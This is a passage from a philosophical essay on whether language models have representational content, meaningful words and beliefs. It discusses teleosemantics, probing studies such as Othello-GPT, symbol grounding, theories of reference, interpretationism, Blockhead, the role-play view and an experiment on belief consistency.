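Millière and Buckner draw two testable conditions from these theories. Under the information condition, a state must reliably carry information about what it represents. Under the use condition, the system must rely on that information, so that changing the state changes the system's behaviour in a way that makes sense given the state's supposed content.

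Their example is grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good language model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. To find out whether the model represents the subject as plural, researchers take many sentences whose subjects are labeled singular or plural and record the model's activations at one layer. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the number from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about the subject's number.

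The model might still not use the information about grammatical number. To test whether it does, researchers remove that information while leaving the rest of the activations intact as far as possible. If the model then stops matching verbs to subjects, it was relying on that information. Researchers who did this in 2022 found that erasing the information directly impaired agreement.

A state can pass both tests even if it cannot be wrong. The frog's R carries information about whether a fly or a bee is present, and it moves the tongue, so it passes both tests for the content "fly or bee". The same difficulty arises in the network if the model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are" and the probe classifies the activations as plural. The state may be wrong about the subject, or it may be right about something else, such as the number of whichever noun influences it most.

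Training can provide the missing standard. People normally write a verb that matches the subject's number, so states that tracked that number helped the network predict text. If this is why training produced the state, its function is to track the subject's number, and "plural" is an error here because the subject is singular. Researchers can change the activations until the probe's output is "singular". Millière and Buckner would count a switch to "is" in the model's text as evidence, though not conclusive, that a misrepresentation caused the wrong verb.

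### The network that learned Othello

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study of this kind. It used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of square names, without the rules or the board.

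On new games, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. The researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the model had not just memorised games.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong on more than 20 per cent of squares. A slightly more complex probe was wrong on 1.7 per cent at the best layer. But a powerful probe might work out the board from a record of the moves, even if the network never did so. The same kind of probe was therefore tested on a network with random weights, which also preserves some information about the moves, and it was wrong on about 26 per cent of squares.

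To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed its activations until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They repeated the change at each later layer because the network tended to undo it. They then counted the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal moves it missed, judged against the altered board. It averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions judged against the same board. In 1,000 further positions that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network can't have learned to handle those positions by remembering games that led to them.

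*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) notes that Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a closely related linear representation. Their probes worked when they classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other, so successful probes alone can't settle whether the state means "black" or "mine". The state's function supports reading it as "mine", since the legality of a move depends on which discs belong to the player making it.

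Millière and Buckner report later research suggesting that the network works out the board with a "bag of heuristics", many rules that each cover a small part of the board and sometimes conflict, rather than with a single procedure. The network combines the rules' results into a prediction that is usually right. The intervention results still stand, and a state can have content even if the system computes it by crude rules, as the frog does. But the finding weakens the claim that the network has a coherent model of the whole game. Millière and Buckner also find no evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to try out future moves.

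### How far language models meet the conditions

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet conditions from all the leading naturalistic theories. They rely on probes and interventions like those used on Othello-GPT as evidence of information and causal influence. They add that Anthropic's researchers, tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse, found that components for a possible rhyme became active before the model wrote the line that would end with it.

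Another condition, which Goldstein and Levinstein take from Fodor, is that representations affect behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Here they cite evidence that networks model the processes that produce their data. For instance, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes that could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Meta's language model Llama-2. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite networks that learned to represent the probable hidden state of the process generating their training sequences.

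Their evidence about structure comes partly from a 2022 study of an older model, GPT-3. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave it grids of zeros containing a single 1, with labels for where the 1 was. Given examples of only some directions, such as north and east, it could label the others, even on grids the researchers had rotated. It could also extend a numerical code for colours from shades of red to shades of blue. This suggests that its concepts of directions and colours are related to one another much as the directions and colours themselves are.

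Goldstein and Levinstein apply teleosemantics by comparing training to natural selection, because training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. Unlike random mutation, the training algorithm adjusts weights in the direction that reduces error, but they think this difference is irrelevant. They seem right, since learning isn't random either and can still give a state a function. But the comparison doesn't show that every state has a function. Training may leave patterns in a network that never helped it predict anything, just as the heart's thumping is a byproduct of pumping blood, so researchers need evidence that a particular state has a function.

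The case is strongest for Othello-GPT's states for individual squares, which pass both tests and plausibly exist because they helped the network predict moves. The evidence for ordinary language models is more scattered. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes show that Llama-2 carries information about places, but not that it uses the information. GPT-3's success with grids is evidence about its answers, and we have to infer its internal structure from them. Because these findings come from different models, they don't show that any single state meets all the conditions.

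Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge negative results too, including the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to conclude that B is A. They allow that representation may come in degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions slightly. They conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether these amount to beliefs, which they think also require stable dispositions to act.

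Even a state that meets every condition may be only about text. Whether a noun is singular or plural is a fact about a sentence, and Goldstein and Levinstein grant that the rules of Othello are like a grammar that permits some moves and forbids others. Millière and Buckner doubt that predicting the next token could by itself give a state the function of representing the world outside the text, although they report an argument that post-training can do so by rewarding factual accuracy.

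## Whether words learned from text alone are about the world

Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every character she looks up leads her to more characters, and she never connects any of them to a horse or a hamburger. Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 to introduce the symbol grounding problem. He asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", a phrase that *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes. A language model that has learned only from text seems to be in the same position as the person with the dictionary.

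Harnad thought that some symbols must get their meaning through the senses. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes two kinds of sensory representation in his proposal. Iconic representations are analogues of the patterns that objects project onto a sensory surface such as the retina, and they let a system tell one thing from another. Categorical representations keep only the features that members of a category share, so the system can identify something as a horse. The names of these categories are the basic grounded symbols, which the system can combine to build the rest of its language. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn the word "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". Harnad expected neural networks to learn the categories and symbolic programs to combine their names.

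Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that Harnad's proposal only connects one kind of representation to another. If the word "horse" is linked to a stored visual pattern, the word is about horses only if the pattern is, and Harnad still has to explain why the pattern is about horses. Searle made a similar point when he imagined himself inside a robot whose camera only gave him more symbols. Harnad's defenders can answer that the pattern is about horses because it resembles them or because horses cause it. But then resemblance or causation provides the connection to the world, and whether text could provide such a connection too is an open question.

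### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language, such as text, cannot learn what words mean, because meaning relates expressions to what speakers intend to communicate. They imagined two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, who talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers messages itself. Bender and Koller concluded that the octopus could not have learned what "coconut" means, because it has never connected the signal for the word with a coconut.

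They also expected the octopus to fail in practice, for instance when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now often give plausible answers to such questions, so Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story with castaways who might never notice the change. The argument then no longer depends on what models can do, but its only remaining support is the intuition that the octopus's messages mean nothing. That intuition may be about the octopus rather than its messages, since the octopus could fail to know what "coconut" refers to even if the word, in its messages, refers to coconuts.

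The linguists Anastasia Giannakidou and Alda Mari (2024) make an argument about belief instead. *The Human and the Mechanical* begins with what people do when they assert something. A speaker who says "It is raining" commits herself fully to its truth. "It must be raining" expresses a weaker commitment, which is why it sounds odd from someone watching the rain through a window. "It might be raining" commits her to almost nothing. Giannakidou and Mari call the assessment behind such choices a veridicality judgment, and say that it draws on both evidence about the world and the speaker's own perspective. That perspective includes her desires, prejudices and background beliefs, and influences which sources she trusts.

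They grant that ChatGPT has textual information, but deny that it has a perspective or any relation to reality that would let it check that information. They conclude that "mechanical minds" can't form beliefs, even false ones. ChatGPT can't lie either, because a liar must judge what is true before deciding to say something else.

Giannakidou and Mari's own examples weaken both parts of this argument. They say that a speaker's preferences play no role in whether she can truthfully assert that someone called Ariadne read *War and Peace*, so a lack of preferences can't be what prevents ChatGPT from judging such a plain matter of fact. They also accept that a report from a reliable source is evidence for a person, and a model's training text consists largely of reports. People also rely on texts for beliefs they can't check by looking, such as the belief that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. Through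 such reports the model in the mayor example can track who was in office in March, so it is related to reality in at least that way. Giannakidou and Mari need to explain why text can connect a human reader to the world but not a machine.

### Borrowed names

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two cases to ask what makes a word refer to something. In the first, ants crawling through sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. Luke is mistaken, because Kurt Gödel proved that result. But he has still said something about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, whereas the ants have not said anything about anyone.

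Luke's only substantial belief about "Peano" may come from one false sentence, and that belief is actually true of Gödel, so it can't be what connects the name to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen explain the connection using externalism, the view that reference depends partly on facts outside a speaker's head. On Kripke's version, someone gives a person a name, which then passes from speaker to speaker. Luke refers to Peano because the chain behind his use of the name leads back to Peano. Hilary Putnam added that ordinary speakers defer to experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if she points at an elm and says "This is a beech", so her word "beech" refers to beeches.

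Suppose a language model learns from the sentence Luke read. In the octopus argument, the model's input is only form. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the words in that input have histories, and that a word's history can settle what it refers to even if the model has no access to that history. They think the central question is whether the model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They take the model's ordinary-looking conversation as some evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have proved it.

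In addition to a chain, however, Kripke required that a speaker who borrows a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. In one of his examples, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. When she calls the aardvark, she isn't referring to the emperor, even though she got the name from people who were. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion does not follow from externalism, because Kripke's theory requires this intention. Luke can have the intention while knowing nothing about Peano, but it is unclear whether a language model can have it.

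Millière and Buckner report that Gary Ostertag raises the same difficulty, and they describe two answers to it. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention, because engineers build the model to reproduce patterns in past text, which keeps its use of a name continuous with earlier uses. Jessica Pepp rejects the requirement. She points to cases in which people refer to something involuntarily, and argues that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on a name's reference.

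The aardvark example shows that something has to distinguish continuing an old use of a name from starting a new one, but not that this must be an intention. If a user says that her aardvark is called Napoleon and asks what Napoleon should eat, a capable model will suggest insects. If she then asks who lost the battle of Waterloo, it will name the emperor. So something in the model separates the two uses, which makes a functional substitute for intention, like Koch's, plausible.

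Pepp's account requires less, and may count too many words as referring. Suppose a program joins names from a biographical dictionary to random phrases and prints "Peano invented marmalade". The name reached the program through a chain that leads back to Peano, so on Pepp's account mechanical repetition seems to be enough to make it refer to him. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the output of a random sentence generator has no meaning until somebody interprets it. Pepp's supporters could accept that the name refers, but then a word can refer even though the system that produced it plainly believes nothing about Peano.

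Reference still matters for the mayor example. If Brandt won in June, the model's answer in September is a false statement about Alvarez only if "Alvarez" refers to her. Otherwise the answer is neither true nor false. Mandelkern and Linzen defend only the claim that the model's words refer, which they distinguish from the claim that the model itself refers to anything by using them. Whether the model believes that Alvarez is mayor is a further question.

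### Names that nobody has used before

A theory on which a language model borrows the meanings of its words from people can't easily explain new names. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald defend a view they call bibliotechnism, on which a language model is a cultural technology, something like a library, and its output inherits meaning from the human writing it learned from. Millière and Buckner describe a problem that Lederman and Mahowald raise for their own view. A language model can draw a picture out of typed characters and make up a name for one part of the picture. No person gave that part its name, so if the name refers to it, that reference originates with the model.

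Suppose the model draws a cat and calls its tail "the zindle". A defender of inherited meaning might say that "the zindle" is short for "the cat's tail", a description made entirely of words with inherited meanings. But someone or something has to make the new word stand for that description, and that seems to require an intention.

Lederman and Mahowald respond, on interpretationist grounds, that models may have such intentions. Pepp suggests something more primitive, an ability to have a particular object in mind, which a model might get from processing its input and the text it has already produced. Researchers could test part of her suggestion. If the activations at the word "zindle" carried information about the characters that form the tail, and changing those activations made the model redraw the ears when asked for a longer zindle, that would be evidence that something inside the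 model connected the name to the tail, and it would be harder to explain as mere repetition of what people have written.

### Meaning from a word's role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that the debate gives reference too much importance. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, but neither has an obvious object in the world to refer to. On their view, which draws on conceptual role semantics, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. A perpetual motion machine, for example, is a machine that runs forever without fuel, which physics rules out. Anyone who grasps enough of these connections has the concept. Human writing contains plenty of evidence about such connections, so a language model could learn them without seeing anything.

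This is most convincing for logical words. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the meaning of "and" may consist entirely of the inferences people draw with it, in which case a model could learn it completely from text. They think few other words are like this. Even "perpetual motion machine" contains "motion" and "machine", which apply to real things, and its role in inference depends partly on theirs.

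The main difficulty is that a word's role in inference doesn't settle the truth conditions of sentences containing it, meaning what the world would have to be like for them to be true. In one of Putnam's thought experiments, a distant planet called Twin Earth is just like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet learns chemistry, people on both make the same inferences with the word "water". They say that it is wet, falls as rain and quenches thirst. But the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, so "This glass contains water" can be true on one planet and false on the other.

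A defender of conceptual role could count causal connections with the speaker's surroundings as part of the role. Ned Block's original version required concepts to mediate between sensory input and behaviour. But a model trained only on text has neither sensory input nor behaviour in any straightforward sense, so including these connections brings back the question that Piantadosi and Hill hoped to avoid. It is more promising to combine the two accounts, so that the inherited history of the word "water" determines what it refers to and its role explains what a speaker can infer with it. Luke refers to Peano but can infer little about him. A language model trained on biographies could infer much more, and like Luke, it would not need to have met Peano.

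Another objection is that learning statistical connections between words is not the same as making inferences with them. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that making a claim means taking on a commitment. Other people can ask the speaker for reasons, and she can lose her entitlement to the claim if she has none. Fenoglio argues that language models never take on such commitments, because only people assess the models' output and answer for the consequences. He concludes that the meaning of the output depends entirely on how people take it up, and that more capable models would not change this.

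A model will often give reasons when a user challenges it, and withdraw a claim it can't support. Fenoglio replies that no behaviour could settle the matter, since it depends on whether the system has a position in a practice where others can hold it to account. That is a serious reason to doubt that a model makes promises or takes responsibility, but a weaker reason to say that its words have no meaning of their own. If Luke's message never reached his friend, nobody would assess it or act on it, but it would still be a false sentence about Peano.

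### Training on factual accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a model's internal states as well as its words. These states are vectors (lists of numbers), and training places the vectors of words that occur in similar contexts close together. That makes them less arbitrary than the symbols in Harnad's problem, but a vector's closeness to other vectors doesn't connect it to anything outside the model. They call this the vector grounding problem, and their solution applies teleosemantics. On this view, to be about something in the world, a state must carry information about it and have acquired the function of doing so.

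They think information is the easier condition to meet. People write about the world, so patterns in their writing reflect patterns in the world. The model's connection to the world is indirect, but so are many of ours, such as most people's connection to enriched uranium.

Function is harder to establish, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore consider post-training, using a simplified example in which judges rank answers only by truthfulness. Training on these rankings favours internal states that help the model answer accurately. Suppose some of those states carry information about who was mayor in March, and training strengthened them because this information led to correct answers. Their function is then to carry that information, and a state that leads the model to name the wrong person misrepresents who was mayor. A model can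 make many such errors and still have states with this function.

Jumbly Grindrod objected that post-training is a marginal procedure. Models are already impressive before it starts, so it would be odd if post-training determined whether they have intentionality. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having meaningful states are different things, and that many simple organisms have such states. This is a fair answer, but readers who think that Swampman has beliefs will not accept one consequence of their view. They imagine two models with identical weights, one of which went through both stages of training while the other reached the same weights in pretraining alone, by an extraordinary accident. Any state that owes its content to feedback about accuracy would have that content only in the first model.

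A more practical difficulty is that judges reward what they believe to be true, so if they share a mistake, the training favours the mistaken answer. The state might therefore have the function of tracking the judges' opinions instead of the facts, much as the frog's state might represent small, dark, moving things instead of flies. The two descriptions of the trained state lead to different predictions, because a state that tracks opinions will repeat the judges' errors. The choice between them therefore matters, although Coelho Mollo and Millière consider worries about exact content misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific theories. Their argument is strongest where judges check answers against good records, and they limit it to subjects on which the feedback stressed accuracy.

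They argue more tentatively that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough. Thousands of differently worded sentences may report the same election. A network that represents who won can predict many of these sentences without storing each one, so training to predict text may favour a state that tracks the winner. Their best evidence is Othello-GPT, whose internal states representing the squares of the board helped it predict legal moves. They accept that ordinary text has no fixed rules like Othello's, and expect pretraining to produce such states only in limited areas.

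Even where the whole argument succeeds, Coelho Mollo and Millière do not conclude that the model understands or knows anything. They point out that neurons in the visual cortex represent edges but have no knowledge about them.

### Cameras, tools and robots

If training on text can give states this kind of function, a system does not need sensors for its words to be about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that sensors are not sufficient either. Their example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match photographs with captions. CLIP learns to link image vectors to text vectors, but the only measure of success in its training is correct matching, so they doubt that its states have the function of representing things outside the data.

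This seems too harsh by their own standards. Othello-GPT was also trained only to predict correctly, and they accept that its states came to represent the board because this helped it predict. A caption usually matches a photograph because it describes what was in front of the camera, so a state that tracked dogs would help CLIP match pictures of dogs with captions about them. Researchers can use probes and interventions to investigate whether CLIP has such states, as they did with Othello-GPT.

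Robots provide a clearer contrast. In Google's SayCan, a language model divides an instruction into simple actions for a robot to carry out, but the robot's successes and failures never change the model's weights, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. In RT-2, a later system, engineers trained the network further to produce actions that achieve physical goals. If a state helps the robot to grasp a cup because it carries information about where the cup is, training can give it the function of tracking the cup's position. The standard of success is then whether the robot grasps the cup, which requires no judge's opinion.

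The same reasoning applies to a model that uses software tools. Engineers often say that a search engine or a database "grounds" a model's answers, but they use the word in a different sense. The retrieved pages are more text, and something still has to connect that text to the world. A search can bring the model in the mayor example up to date, but if "Alvarez" refers to Alvarez after the search, it already did before. A model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message also receives new information about whether the program works. Its states acquire no new functions from this if its weights stay fixed, but they may acquire the function of tracking what a program will do if engineers train the model on whether its programs run correctly.

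A camera would also provide the evidence that Giannakidou and Mari say machines lack. A simple rain detector could have a camera at the window and a printer that prints "It is raining" whenever drops cross the picture. The words refer to rain because the detector's makers took them from English, and the message depends on the weather. Still, hardly anyone would say the detector believes it is raining. It can't weigh a forecast against what the camera shows, or change "is" to "might be" when the lens is dirty. A language model connected to the same camera could do both, and whether that would amount to belief depends on what belief requires besides words that refer and evidence about what they refer to.

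## The view that a system believes whatever best predicts its behaviour

Interpretationists can explain why hardly anyone would say the rain detector has a belief. One rule about drops crossing a picture already predicts everything the detector does, so attributing a belief to it would not improve the prediction. Attributing beliefs to a person, and perhaps to a language model, does help predict their behaviour, and interpretationists think that is all it takes to have beliefs. As Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman state the view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

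### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version of the view. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will work as its designers intended, as most people do with an alarm clock. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent:

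1. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it can detect.
2. Work out what it ought to want, given its needs or its purpose.
3. Predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

Dennett held that a system really does have beliefs if its behaviour can be predicted reliably, over a wide range of situations, by attributing beliefs and goals to it. For example, a chess player who leaves her queen undefended can predict that a good program will take it, by assuming that the program is trying to win and has registered that the queen is undefended. Nobody could predict the program's next move during a game by calculating the voltages in the computer's chips.

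Dennett imagined Martians who know enough physics to predict every movement on Earth without thinking of anyone as having a mind, to show why mechanical causes are no obstacle. They watch a stockbroker order some shares by telephone, and predict exactly how his fingers and vocal cords will move. But they miss that he could have placed the same order in other words, or by letter, with the same effect on the market. We can see what these possibilities have in common only if we describe him as wanting the shares and believing that placing an order is how to get them. Lewis thought that a complete non-rational explanation of a belief left no room for a rational one. On Dennett's view both can be complete, because they describe different patterns in the same events.

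The method also works, just about, on a thermostat, which turns on the boiler when it "believes" the room is too cold. Dennett accepted this, and thought that thermostats differ from people only in degree. A thermostat's belief has very little definite content, since the same device could control a bath or a greenhouse. Each sense and each kind of behaviour we add to a system rules out some interpretations of its beliefs. More than one may remain, so this would not have satisfied Ross. But Dennett didn't think human beliefs were perfectly definite either.

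### Davidson's interpreter

Donald Davidson started from a different problem, which was how to interpret a speaker of an unknown language. His imagined interpreter can observe only which sentences the speaker accepts, and in what circumstances. If the speaker, Kurt, usually accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining near him, she may guess that the sentence means that it is raining. But this assumes that Kurt is usually right about the weather. She needs to know what he believes to work out what he means, and vice versa. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, by which she should prefer interpretations that make Kurt's beliefs mostly true, as far as she can judge, and consistent with one another. Davidson thought that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about what a speaker believes.

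Davidson also held that every mental event is a physical event and that people's reasons cause their actions. But he denied that strict laws connect beliefs, described as beliefs, with physical states. We attribute beliefs partly by asking what it would be rational to think, and physicists ask nothing comparable about particles. So on his view, too, a mechanically caused state can be a belief. Kim objected that, if this combination of claims is true, the content of a belief seems to contribute nothing to what the belief causes.

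Charity implies that if a machine has beliefs at all, most of them must be true, because no charitable interpretation would give it mostly false ones. One objection is that an interpreter who shares a machine's errors will count them as truths. Davidson replied that even an interpreter who knew everything would have to find most of a speaker's beliefs true. Many philosophers doubt that this settles the matter, and even if it did, it would not show that any particular belief is true. When the program without a search engine prints "Alvarez" in September after Brandt has won, the most charitable interpretation of everything it prints is that it falsely believes that Alvarez is mayor but also has many dull true beliefs, such as that towns have mayors.

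### From answering questions to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever reach a much stronger conclusion about language models without adopting a theory of belief. They start from the everyday observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They add that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a subject knows things about it, and that anything that knows something believes it. They also argue that answering is an action, that actions come from intentions, and that anything with intentions has goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, plans and the ability to reason.

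The argument depends mostly on its first step. Someone could say that users are speaking loosely when they say ChatGPT answered them, or that they are playing make-believe. Cappelen and Dever reply that children at a pretend tea party can stop whenever they like, or decide that the leaf they were using as a cup is now a plate. Users don't have this freedom. If ChatGPT prints that Madrid is the capital of Spain, they can't decide to take this as a question about films. This is convincing evidence that users mean what they say, but they could still be wrong.

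Cappelen and Dever argue that people are extremely good at telling which things have minds. They would put the success rate well above 99 per cent, since few of us treat refrigerators as thinkers or neighbours as mindless. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA, which followed simple rules for rephrasing what users typed, fooled some people, but not for long. But we built this record almost entirely in a world where only people could hold a conversation. A language model learns from what people write, so it would produce many of the signs we rely on whether or not it had the mental states that usually underlie them. Cappelen and Dever also consider the worry that we detect people rather than minds, and reply that readers readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with strange bodies. However, nobody can check whether those attributions are correct, so they are weak evidence of our accuracy with unfamiliar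 things.

### Arguments that explain the appearance away

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defends a more cautious position against two common ways of debunking such attributions. Some critics point to language models' failures. A student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's has probably memorised answers, and these critics suspect that language models do something similar. For example, in an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon at the hospital says, "That boy is my son." The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models have given that answer even when the riddle was changed to say that the mother died.

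In reply, Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a mistake people make. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Nobody infers that they can't reason. A failure counts against a capacity only if the lack of that capacity is the best explanation for the failure. This is fair, but defenders can't explain every failure as a slip. If they did, the claim that a model has a certain belief would no longer predict anything, and an interpretationist would have to conclude that the model doesn't have the belief.

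Other critics say we don't need beliefs to explain a language model's output, because the model only multiplies matrices or only predicts the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that such an explanation makes belief superfluous only if it competes with the explanation in terms of belief and is better. It isn't obvious that the two compete, since an account of someone's neurons doesn't compete with an account of her reasons, and predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is itself a logical task. It also isn't obvious that the critics' explanation is better. Matrix multiplication can explain any output after the fact, but it doesn't help a user predict which questions the model will get right.

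Grzankowski and colleagues make an exception for consciousness. People have written a great deal about their experiences, so training on that text may fully explain why a model describes experiences of its own, even if it has none. A sceptic could add that training on human text also explains why a model prints "I believe". The difference is that a belief should affect much more than reports, including what the believer recommends, what it bets on and which risks it accepts. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that people may credit language models with belief in a lean sense, as an internal state with the right content and the right effects, without crediting them with experience.

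### The lookup-table machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that seems to refute any theory on which behaviour is enough for a mind. Its programmers store every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's contributions are all sensible. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything so far and prints the next line. It can converse this way for an hour as well as a clever person could. Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that all the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

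Nobody could build Blockhead, because its list would be impossibly long, as would a phrase-book version of Searle's rulebook. But a theory of what belief consists in should hold even for machines that can't be built, so Blockhead is still a problem for interpretationists. They have to accept that it has beliefs for an hour or add a requirement about how a system produces its behaviour. The second option seems better, but it means giving up the claim that prediction is all that matters.

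Cappelen and Dever avoid the problem because they treat conversation only as evidence of a mind. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, it is reasonable to suspect him even though he might be innocent. Similarly, the possibility of a machine that talks without thinking does not show that ChatGPT is one. To show that, a critic would have to identify what Blockhead lacks and show that ChatGPT lacks it too. The most obvious candidate is working things out, which Blockhead never does. A language model has far too few weights to store a table of conversations, so it must compute most of its replies. But it may have memorised particular answers, such as 42 × 17 = 714.

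### A chatbot that plays characters

Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. During training, the network learned to continue text by many kinds of writers, so when a prompt describes a helpful assistant, it continues the text as that assistant would. On this view, "I believe that Paris is in France" is a line spoken in character, and the belief is no more the network's own than Hamlet's suspicions are the actor's.

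Their best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, and a user narrows it down by asking questions such as whether it is alive or bigger than a car. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. A person who had thought of an elephant would say "elephant" every time. The chatbot apparently had no object in mind and could have continued as any of several characters, each with a different object in mind.

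Cappelen and Dever object that playing a role requires more mental states than answering a question. An actor who pretends to say that Madrid is the capital of Spain must have a plan to play the part and a belief about which words suit it. If we have to credit the chatbot with that many mental states, they would rather credit it with the ones it seems to have. This objection works against anyone who thinks a hidden actor chooses the chatbot's lines, but Shanahan and colleagues don't need an actor. They can say that the network produces text appropriate to a character without planning anything, and that "role-play" is only a comparison.

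The twenty questions game shows that a chatbot's claim to have something in mind can be false, but some of what it prints may still reflect a settled state. If the user regenerates an answer about the capital of Spain, a good model will keep printing "Madrid" in many different voices, unless the character it is playing would give another answer. Researchers have to test a model's stability subject by subject, by asking the same thing repeatedly and in different ways, or by looking inside the network, as some have done with truth probes while a model plays a character who is wrong.

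### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) based an experiment on the interpretationist idea. They gave nine language models yes-or-no questions whose answers the models had to estimate from incomplete evidence. One set was about whether patients in an American health survey had chronic kidney disease. Another used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. The third was about which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result. Each set contained 500 cases, and each model received 16 prompts about every case.

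Three of the prompts asked how likely the answer was to be yes, one of them as an exact probability. The other thirteen asked for decisions, such as whether to screen a patient or vote to eliminate a player. One of these left the standard for deciding to the model, and the rest set a threshold of 5, 10, 20 or 33.3 per cent, stated in one of three equivalent ways. For the 10 per cent threshold, a model might read that it should screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10 per cent, that missing a case was nine times as bad as an unnecessary screening, or that a bet would win nine points if the patient was ill and lose one if not. Someone who wants the best average result should say yes to each at any probability above 10 per cent. So a model that consistently gave a patient a 15 per cent chance of disease should say yes at the two lower thresholds and no at the two higher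 ones.

The researchers supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers about a case. They interpreted it as the model's degree of belief that the answer was yes. The exact probability that the model stated should be close to z. For each decision, the chance of a yes should rise with z according to a simple rule:

log-odds of yes = a + b × log-odds of z, with b greater than 0

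The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Each prompt has its own numbers a and b, which are the same for every case. They determine how high z must be before the model tends to say yes, and how sharply its answers change at that point. Smolin and Wilder fitted a and b on some cases. For each new case, they estimated z from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also did the reverse, estimating z from the decisions and predicting the probability answers.

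The predictions were scored in two ways. The concordance index is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. R-squared is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and R-squared between 60 and 90 per cent. Weaker models scored much lower, roughly in line with their ranking on a general index of capability. Their chance of saying yes still rose with z, but weakly and with a lot of noise. They also often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. This effect was largely absent in the most capable models.

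Someone skilled at fitting curves can find a pattern in almost any data, so it matters that the method also worked on new kinds of questions. When the researchers fitted it on two of the three subjects, or on two of the three ways of stating a standard, it still predicted the best models' decisions on the third, with an R-squared of about 0.6 to 0.8. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

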